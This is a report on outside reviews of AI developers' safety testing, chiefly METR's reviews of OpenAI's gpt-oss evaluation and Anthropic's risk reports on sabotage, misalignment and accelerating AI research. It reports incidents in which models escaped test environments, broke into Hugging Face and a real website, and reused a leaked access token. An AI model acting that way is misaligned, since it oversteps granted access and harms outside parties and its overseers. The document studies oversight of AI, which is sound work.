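Replicating these tests would have meant repeating the training, which OpenAI considered beyond most outsiders. That is a good reason not to ask outsiders to do the training, because a low score might only have shown that they were worse at it. But outsiders could still test a model that OpenAI had already trained, as SecureBio did. On average across four of SecureBio's benchmarks, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3.

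OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists three outside reviewers of the method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has co-written papers on AI agents that exploit software flaws. They received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from OpenAI's rehearsal of the method on another model, o4-mini. They then had a one-hour question-and-answer session with OpenAI's researchers. An hour is short for such a complicated method, but the transcripts and data descriptions gave them far more information than a system card would have.

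The rehearsal handled the problem of timing well. It let the reviewers see how the method worked in practice while OpenAI could still change the final experiments on gpt-oss-120b, and the company did change them. But the reviewers couldn't use transcripts from o4-mini to find a fault that would appear only in the later runs. METR relied on the published paper to check how OpenAI had followed up.

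OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Recommendations had to concern elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. This ruled out a laboratory trial with novices, for example, and probably a larger group of experts for the human baseline.

METR calls the scope of its review "intentionally narrow" and notes that it did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing the weights. The review therefore did not cover one of OpenAI's arguments for the release, that gpt-oss would add little because existing open-weight models were already nearly as capable in biology. Two of the models in that comparison, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while the work was under way. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the argument's weakness, that a series of releases could each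 add little but together reach a dangerous level.

### The number of recommendations OpenAI adopted

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. According to METR, OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine. METR's table shows eight as adopted, plus one that METR considers only partly addressed, in which it asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI lists that recommendation among those it implemented, which probably accounts for the difference.

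The model card gives no separate figure for METR, so the nine it reports is not a count of METR's recommendations. It is the number of urgent recommendations from all the reviewers that OpenAI acted on, out of 12. In total, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's, because subtracting METR's recommendations leaves the other reviewers with five recommendations overall but six urgent ones. Perhaps OpenAI merged overlapping recommendations and counted a merged one as urgent if any reviewer had. A full list showing who recommended what would have prevented the confusion.

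OpenAI was more willing to improve its elicitation than to add tests. By METR's count, it adopted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation and two of the six on additional tests.

In the model card, OpenAI explains why it rejected three urgent recommendations. These seem to have come from SecureBio or Kang, because METR considers all six of its own at least partly addressed. One was to let the model attempt every task several times and keep the best attempt. OpenAI replied that it had already tried this in part and expected little more from it. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same signal.

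The third rejected recommendation concerned attackers who combine models, using a closed model wherever it will answer and an open one for the rest. OpenAI replied that the comparison would show little because closed models seldom refuse the harmless questions in most of its tests. That is true of those questions, but it also means they can't measure one of the main dangers of an open-weight model, that it may answer what other models refuse. The comparison would have been more informative for the one exception OpenAI mentions, apparently its long-form questions about creating biological threats.

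### METR's six urgent recommendations

| METR's recommendation | OpenAI's response | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Run more robustness checks on ProtocolQA | Corrected a version that overstated scores and re-ran all the models | Implemented |
| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Trained the model to find errors that o3 had inserted into laboratory procedures | Implemented |
| Show how biology and cyber scores change with more computing effort per question | Published a curve for the tacit-knowledge test | Implemented |
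| State the computing power, skill and data that a low-resource attacker would have | Described the assumed attacker in the paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published scores for a version trained only to stop refusing | Implemented |
| Give clear criteria for High and justify the use of ProtocolQA | Explained the use of ProtocolQA but not the criteria | Partly addressed |

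METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because it could decide the classification. The earlier model o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss could pass that test, OpenAI might have had to classify it as High.

METR does not specify what was wrong with the earlier version of ProtocolQA. OpenAI says in the model card that it re-ran o3 with a list of blocked websites, so perhaps models with a browser had been finding the original procedures online. The error had made models look more capable than they were, and correcting it moved their scores further from the threshold. Methodology reviews usually miss faults in how a test is run, but here the request for more checks seems to have uncovered one.

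The recommendation on training data probably did the most to strengthen OpenAI's conclusion, because the model still fell short of the experts after training in the skill being tested. The result isn't conclusive, since o3 had invented the errors in the training data and was worse than the experts at finding errors. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training dataset was fairly small and that better tools might have raised the scores.

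The curve for the tacit-knowledge test helps less. OpenAI had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the score. The technique is less simple to apply to ProtocolQA, which has open-ended answers, and the paper has no equivalent curve for that test. Wallace and colleagues published curves for the hacking challenges, which METR's summary doesn't mention.

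METR had asked OpenAI to state the assumptions behind its threat model, but it had no mandate to ask whether the model would be dangerous in the hands of someone with more resources. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then releases the new weights, which others could develop further.

OpenAI also responded to the robustness recommendation with a new test, evidently TroubleshootingBench, which it was still using for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Scientists submitted more than 100 procedures, and OpenAI kept 52. That is a lot to organise in 14 business days, so the work may have begun before the review. In the fine-tuning paper, Wallace and colleagues compared models with 12 experts on one question per procedure. This avoids the problem of related questions, but with only 52 questions, a score near the threshold of 36.4 per cent has a margin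 of error of about 13 points.

### The unpublished criteria for High

When METR asked OpenAI for its criteria, OpenAI first said that it classifies models through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. METR raised the matter again after seeing the published paper, and OpenAI then said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or the procedure it had followed to register them. METR therefore could not check whether OpenAI had set them before seeing the results, as pre-registration requires.

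Even if OpenAI had shared all this, METR's task would still have been to check that OpenAI's justifications for the thresholds were clear and that OpenAI had elicited the evidence properly, not to judge whether the justifications were valid. METR could therefore have found every test sound without addressing whether a model just below the thresholds would be safe to release.

METR says that a developer pre-registering its thresholds would ideally publish them and leave them unchanged from one model to the next, but that this is difficult when the developer adds new tests. As a compromise, METR suggests that the developer update its thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

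OpenAI's decision to keep ProtocolQA is hard to interpret without the missing criteria. Keeping a test that every model failed would make High harder to reach if a model had to pass every test, but could only make it easier if a single pass were enough. A single pass evidently wasn't enough, or OpenAI would have rated o3 High, but how many passes it required is unknown. OpenAI describes ProtocolQA as a "required component of the assessment", which could mean that OpenAI has to run the test or that a model has to pass it.

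The baselines were unclear too. OpenAI's model card describes the 54 per cent baseline on ProtocolQA as the experts' "consensus" score, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the tacit-knowledge test, the card gives an 80th-percentile score of 63 per cent and a consensus score of 80 per cent, and o3 beat only the lower one. METR's count of three passes for o3 therefore depends on using the lower baseline.

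OpenAI has since become more open about its thresholds. GPT-6 Astra missed only ProtocolQA among the High biology tests, as o3 had by METR's count, but OpenAI treated Astra, unlike o3, as High. Both decisions may be right, because the set of tests had changed and Astra also beat the higher baseline for tacit knowledge. But OpenAI still has not published a rule that would let an outsider derive both decisions.

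### What METR could publish

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. The account appeared on 23 October 2025, 11 weeks after the gpt-oss release. METR says it made one material edit after OpenAI's review but did not change its conclusions.

METR had originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft when discussing OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. Companies often keep drafts confidential, with good reason, because researchers need to be able to change their minds. But the removed passage concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR still considered unresolved, and readers can't tell whether the differences were trivial or whether, say, OpenAI had written down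 criteria and then deleted them. METR described the edit, so readers at least know that something relevant is missing.

### Advice or formal vetting

In formal vetting, the developer must obtain the review in advance, and the reviewers are qualified, independent and accountable for their opinion. OpenAI chose to have this review, picked the reviewers and set their terms. The reviewers were well qualified. METR had experience in elicitation, SecureBio in biology and Kang in hacking by AI agents.

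The reviewers were not fully independent. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, but OpenAI and other companies have given it access to models and free use of them. SecureBio had written the virology questions that OpenAI used, so it was partly reviewing its own work.

METR also gave no opinion on whether the tests justified the conclusion that gpt-oss-120b was below High. It made recommendations and recorded what became of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) fairly describes the work as "input" to OpenAI's risk assessment. OpenAI writes in the model card that it engaged the experts to "independently review and validate" its methodology, which readers could easily take to mean that the experts had approved it.

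The review was therefore advice and not formal vetting, and OpenAI was free to ignore it. The company still acted on half of the recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting three urgent ones. The paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, later went through academic peer review as well, and the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted it for 2026. By then the weights had been public for months, so peer review could not have affected their release.

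### Reviews since gpt-oss

In November 2025, OpenAI hoped to extend the approach to other cases in which outsiders can't practically run a test or no outside test exists. There is no public sign that it has done so. METR's list of published work, which runs to November 2026, includes no other methodology review for OpenAI. METR has instead tested models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and helped look for weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve METR's post about Sol in June 2026. OpenAI's May 2026 advice for outside evaluators is about running tests and does not discuss methodology reviews.

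No other developer appears to have published a comparable outside review of its biology or cyber tests either. Some may have commissioned one in confidence, and a reviewer with a contract like METR's could not announce the review without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information, assessed the risks of the companies' internal use of AI, not a particular test protocol.

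Anthropic has come closest to a similar review. Five days after publishing its account of the gpt-oss review, METR (2025) published a review of a report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage people's work. It has since reviewed several more of the company's risk reports. In these reviews, METR examines a whole written argument, in which capability tests are only part of the evidence. It also gives an opinion, which can be unfavourable. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not "adequately" support its conclusion.

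## Worked example: METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and stated how far it agreed with the reports. Anthropic has also written outside review into its policy, on terms in some respects better than those METR worked under.

### The review clause in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months and sets rules for outside reviews of them. The company admits that there is no established procedure for such reviews and that it is approaching them "as an experiment".

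Reviewers must have significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the work and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people may be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reason to be candid, so it advises against teams whose revenue and reputation depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, this allows a team that gets 90% of its income from them. The clause also doesn't mention job offers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects a majority of Anthropic's board, must approve the choice of reviewer.

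The reviewers get a nearly complete report. Anthropic may withhold only material that the law forbids it to share or that would lose legal protection if shared. It can't withhold a passage just because it is sensitive. It sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have already approved the report and the release plans that follow from it. Anthropic says it will work towards having the outside review finished before the board's. Until that happens, the reviewers can criticise a decision only after it has been made, whereas formal vetting requires them to examine the case for it beforehand.

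The reviewers must judge whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, which key claims they disagree with, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also assess the redactions in the public version, including whether any redacted material is relevant to their disagreements. They must not disclose confidential information, such as a model's size or cost, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. The clause does not require Anthropic to reply.

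Anthropic must obtain such a review in only two situations. The first is when a risk report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who reads only the public version can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted. If none of them does, the employees who see the unredacted report, at least 200 people, could object. The second situation is when the Trust requests a review, a power that Anthropic (2026) added in April. The Trust may ask for a private review instead of a public one.

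A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Models cross the threshold if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. To count as dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of that doubling in pace.

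On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models, not what it has observed in current ones. A few days earlier, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) had described the July version of the policy as the latest. The announcement did not itself require an outside review, because that duty applies to risk reports. But the next report, due by about mid-February 2027, will need one if it is significantly redacted, which is likely because Anthropic has just withheld most of METR's best evidence on the same subject. The company could perhaps argue that no existing model has crossed the threshold, because its announcement concerned the expected pace of progress, but that would be a strained reading, since the threshold expressly counts expected progress.

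When Anthropic published its earlier risk reports, it had not concluded that any model was highly capable, so the rule about redacted reports did not require any of the reviews METR has published so far.

### The pilot and the first paired reviews

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the company might take on later. They argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The company released the report, METR's review and an internal review on the same day, 28 October 2025. METR thought the exercise came much closer than before to the scrutiny it hoped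 for, but acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

METR next reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided in February 2026 that this model did not cross its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore promised a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. For its review, METR (2026) read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It also used its own measurements of the model, including early results from unreleased tests.

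In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of this report together. One covers the version of 11 February, and the other covers a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March, which METR expected the public text to resemble. Each has an appendix that lists the differences. METR did the same in May, calling the reviews "original" and "updated" and recommending that readers refer to the original.

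Publishing both reviews lets readers see how good the developer's own work was and what the review changed. If METR published only its final opinion, a developer could correct its worst errors during the review and get a more favorable opinion than its first version deserved. Readers who saw only the first opinion would blame the developer for errors it had already agreed to fix. METR writes the updated review before the developer publishes the revision, so that review relies on the developer's promise to make the agreed changes. METR said it would publish a further review if the revised text differed in any way that affected its opinion.

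### The staff survey behind the May 2026 review

The May review is the most useful of the five for people who want to examine a capability measurement, because METR looked at the wording of individual questions. It covers the automated research part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, where the company's case depended mainly on its survey of 16 staff.

Anthropic took the finding that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level (L4) researcher to mean that the model was not close to fully automating AI research. It treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low.

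Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results of its monitoring for signs of faster progress, and examples of mistakes the model had made. The most serious objection to the survey in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns the range of possible answers. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Staff who put the chance at 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as those who put it at zero, so the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low, even if all 16 people surveyed believed it was.

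The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards that answer. Staff could see from its title and opening lines that it would help the company decide whether the model had reached a level in its safety framework. The table containing the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor problem. It worried more about whether people could answer such a question accurately, because its own trials with programmers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. It especially doubted that staff could judge the most that a model they had hardly used could do with better elicitation.

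Five of the 16 participants did not give the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50 per cent and one did not say.

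METR found that small error by asking. It could hardly have found it in the report, which presented the answers as unanimous. Only people with alarming answers got a follow-up message. Anyone who had ticked the reassuring box by mistake was never asked to reconsider, so the follow-ups could only make the total more reassuring. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. A reviewer who has only summaries can say that the procedure was lopsided, but would need to read the messages or talk to the five to say whether it changed anyone's mind.

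METR also disputed the logic of the argument, because showing that full automation was far off didn't show that the risk was low. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people chose only the direction of research, progress could become much faster, and dangerous, without full automation. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early warning for other fields, but wanted an argument for it. It admitted that it lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to investigate the point itself.

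METR rated each main claim separately for the quality of the reasoning and for whether it agreed. The ratings in the updated review include these:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
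| The risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Agree |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agree |

METR could accept the conclusion while doubting the step that led to it because it had other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and customers had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of science. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the risk report, so a reader who learns only that "METR agreed the risk was very low" gets the wrong idea of how good Anthropic's method was. The months of public use help show that the release turned out well, but that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

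METR expected Anthropic to make two small changes, disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" where it described the improvements to the software around the model. METR therefore removed one significant and one minor issue from its updated review. The larger objections remained in both versions, because rewording could not fix a survey that staff had already answered. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, an account of how much each person had used the model, and an answer option such as "less than 1 per cent". It also suggested indicators that don't depend on opinion, such as the efficiency of algorithms over time and spending on research.

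METR began the official review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished both versions on 27 April. It published them on 8 May, nine weeks after the review began. The 30 days that Anthropic's policy allows for a review would have run out before METR sent its draft.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This made the veto less valuable to the company, because people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared. If a developer insists on a veto during a first trial, the reviewer could ask for at least the same permission to disclose that a review is under way.

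### The October 2026 verdict on misalignment

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one it calls Model 2. METR reviewed two sections separately. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the section on whether models might pursue goals their developer did not intend. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report.

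METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have been detected.

Because of that doubt, the agreement means much less than it first appears to. A method that would give a reassuring result whether the risk was low or high provides no evidence about the risk, so the reviewers have to rely on what they know from elsewhere. Here they relied on the limits of the models, which change with every release. Anthropic could cite the October verdict in support of the July models, but it would be of little use for a more capable successor.

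Anthropic again had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, three months after adopting a policy that promises reviewers freedom to publish. This did not breach the policy, because the policy did not require this review. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that Anthropic engaged them before announcing its newer terms for independent evaluators, and that they expect different terms for future work. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments did not change any of their conclusions.

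### Measuring the pace of AI research in November 2026

METR had far more evidence when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research than it had in May. The increase is clearest in comparison with a smaller assessment from 1 September, which examined whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research (METR, 2026). In that assessment, METR relied mainly on scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. A reviewer who works this way can check whether the company's answers are consistent with each other and with the model's behaviour in a few tests, but can't easily discover a measurement that the company didn't mention.

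For the larger project, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data on training, computing power, staff numbers, the use of AI inside the company and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

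METR published the results in two parts on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's own estimate of how much faster the company's research has become. The other part reviews what Anthropic wrote on the subject in August.

The estimate depends mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its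 competitors' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

A faster pace crosses Anthropic's threshold only if automation plausibly explains much of it. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The guess is very uncertain, but the policy sets a low bar, and even half of the acceleration would arguably be a substantial part.

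Anthropic's public statement in August was that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the less definite private version that METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

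METR had the stronger argument. A central estimate just below a threshold doesn't show that the true value is below it. METR's later estimate of 1.9 is a little further from the threshold, but its interval still extends to 2.8. If the uncertainty above 1.9 is roughly bell-shaped, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 40 per cent, which few people would describe as "not yet". Anthropic's phrase fairly reported its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered most to anyone wondering whether the threshold had been crossed.

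METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again assesses the conclusion separately from the argument for it. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. She judged from the public report and the wording of the policy that the models had crossed the threshold.

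Anthropic's position also changed. At the start of that week, it had written in its listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and five days after METR's publication it announced that it had. METR's work may have contributed, but Anthropic cited its own expectations as the reason. The change exposes a weakness in the review clause. Under the policy, Anthropic's own conclusion about the pace of research determines whether a redacted report needs outside review, and in August that conclusion was what most needed checking. If METR had not already been at work, Anthropic's claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" could have gone unchallenged and could also have exempted the company from outside review.

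### Evidence that only the reviewer has seen

Readers can check less of the November assessment than of the May review. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. But Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

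The published figures are thus only part of METR's case, and perhaps the weaker part, but some of them could only have come from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and not a lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to defend.

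For the rest, readers have to trust METR. That is reasonable for factual questions, such as whether the private report contained a certain estimate, since METR read it and Anthropic could have objected, but less so for questions about how to interpret the evidence. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain how to combine it. Another team with the same files might have reached 1.5, and readers could not tell which team had reasoned better.

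The obvious remedy would be a second reviewer with the same access, which would not require Anthropic to reveal anything to its competitors. The policy calls for at least one reviewer and allows the company to divide a report's sections among several according to their expertise. If it does, each section might still have only one reviewer. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

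## Why developers rarely submit their methods, and whether the reasons hold

### The number of public reviews

Since the start of 2025, outsiders have published only one review of a developer's protocol for testing biological or cyber capabilities, which was for gpt-oss. If METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also count, the total is six. METR took part in all six reviews, which cover only two companies. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed the field at the end of 2025, cited the gpt-oss review and METR's first review for Anthropic as early examples of such work.

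In the same period OpenAI alone released at least ten models and agents, from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models, which allows a comparison across the industry. One review is equivalent to a little over 1 per cent of the number of cards, and six reviews to 8 per cent. These figures are approximate because some cards may predate 2025, some releases have no card, and one review can cover several models.

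The 75 cards cite 519 evaluations. Developers ran 68 per cent of them internally, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. So developers are fairly willing to let outsiders test a model but seldom let them examine how the company tests it. A good explanation for the lack of reviews has to account for this difference.

Some developers may have had private reviews that nobody has counted. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it preferred not to identify its evaluators. A private review can improve a company's tests, but it gives customers and governments no extra reason to trust those tests.

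### Stated and inferred reasons

No frontier developer appears to have explained publicly why it doesn't submit its methods for review. The closest thing to an explanation is a report on third-party assessments by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, but it describes the difficulties of outside assessment in general. Researchers have inferred other reasons from companies' behaviour and from other industries.

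| Reason | Stated by developers or inferred by observers | Does it apply to a review of documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Release schedules and staff time | Stated, about repeating tests | Partly: a review takes staff time but little computing power |
| Trade secrets | Stated | For know-how, but not for the model itself |
| Hazardous details in the tests | Stated | For questions and transcripts |
| Legal exposure | Inferred | Yes |
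| Few reviewers and no agreed standard | Stated | Yes |
| Methods that change with every model | Inferred | Yes |
| Wish to keep discretion | Inferred | Yes |
| No reward or duty | Inferred | Yes |

### Release schedules and staff time

The Forum says that replication takes substantial time and computing power. A methodology review needs little computing power, but the people who ran the tests have to answer the reviewers' questions, and they are busiest just before a release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure within companies for safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Answering reviewers' questions at that point is a real burden.

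The burden depends on the kind of review. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's case on automated research took nine weeks, which few launch schedules could fit. The gpt-oss reviewers received a set of documents and an hour with OpenAI's researchers, which was enough for their review to change the final experiments. Reviewers can also do much of the reading months before launch, and the Forum itself considers methodology reviews most valuable early on.

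Companies may worry less about the hours a review takes than about having to repeat a test if the reviewers find a fault. But an undiscovered weakness can also cause delays. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" as a result. The comparison is loose because the failure was in containing the models, not in measuring a capability.

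### Trade secrets and hazardous details

Outside testers need access to the model, which an attacker could exploit. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, worked with 39 experts, including some from frontier developers, to sort the risks by type of access. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised an evaluator's access might be able to copy the model's weights or remove its safety controls. These risks don't arise when a reviewer only reads a test plan, because that requires no access to the model.

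OpenAI (2026) has also reported two accidents during outside tests. In one, the UK AI Security Institute was testing models on simulated networks, with internet access allowed and some safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's AI agent had left in public, and it registered accounts with outside services. In the other, the evaluator Irregular misconfigured a test it had meant to keep offline. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, so the model broke into the real one and used login details it found there.

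These accidents justify caution about who tests a model with its safeguards off, but not withholding a test plan. A careful reader of Irregular's plan might have noticed that the target's name belonged to a real website.

Documents can still give away know-how, since a protocol may describe a developer's best elicitation techniques and its training data, both of which a rival could use. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen. A method reviewer can pose a greater risk of leaks than a tester, who may find out what a model can do without learning how the developer achieved it. This could partly explain why companies let outsiders test their models but not read their protocols.

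However, a company can show a document to a reviewer without publishing it. METR read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and then assessed Anthropic's redactions, considering their scope, the stated reasons for them, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material was important. Courts have a similar problem in patent cases, where, according to Charnock and colleagues, outsiders read a company's source code on its own secured computers, can't take copies away, and have every inspection logged. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that an evaluator under strict rules could pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

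Protecting hazardous details is a weaker reason to refuse outside review. Developers already give some outside testers versions of a model without its usual safeguards, and such a model could answer far more dangerous questions than any test contains. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it did this for o3. Some of the test questions also came from outsiders, since SecureBio wrote the virology set that OpenAI uses. The objection is more serious for tests that contain classified information, because only people with a security clearance could review them, and few of those people are experts in evaluating AI models.

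### Legal exposure

Charnock and colleagues infer that companies may fear the legal consequences of what assessors find. If reviewers warn in writing that a test could not have detected a capability, and someone later uses the model to do serious harm, the warning is evidence that the company knew about the problem. A confidentiality agreement may not keep the warning out of court. After a data breach at Capital One, a US federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. A company that never asked for a review has no such report to hand over, so as long as reviews are voluntary, only the companies that take part face this risk.

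But a court can also demand a company's emails and test records, which may contain the same criticism from its own staff. A review can even help in court. Brundage and colleagues argue that an independent assessment can show that a company took reasonable care. That would help a company that followed the reviewers' advice or had good reasons for rejecting it. A company that ignored a serious warning would be the most exposed, and the public has little interest in protecting it.

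Reviewers face legal risks as well. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have far less money than developers and might be sued over a good-faith finding that hurts a company's share price. Auditors may therefore turn down work on the most dangerous systems, which most need outside scrutiny.

### Reviewers, standards and changing methods

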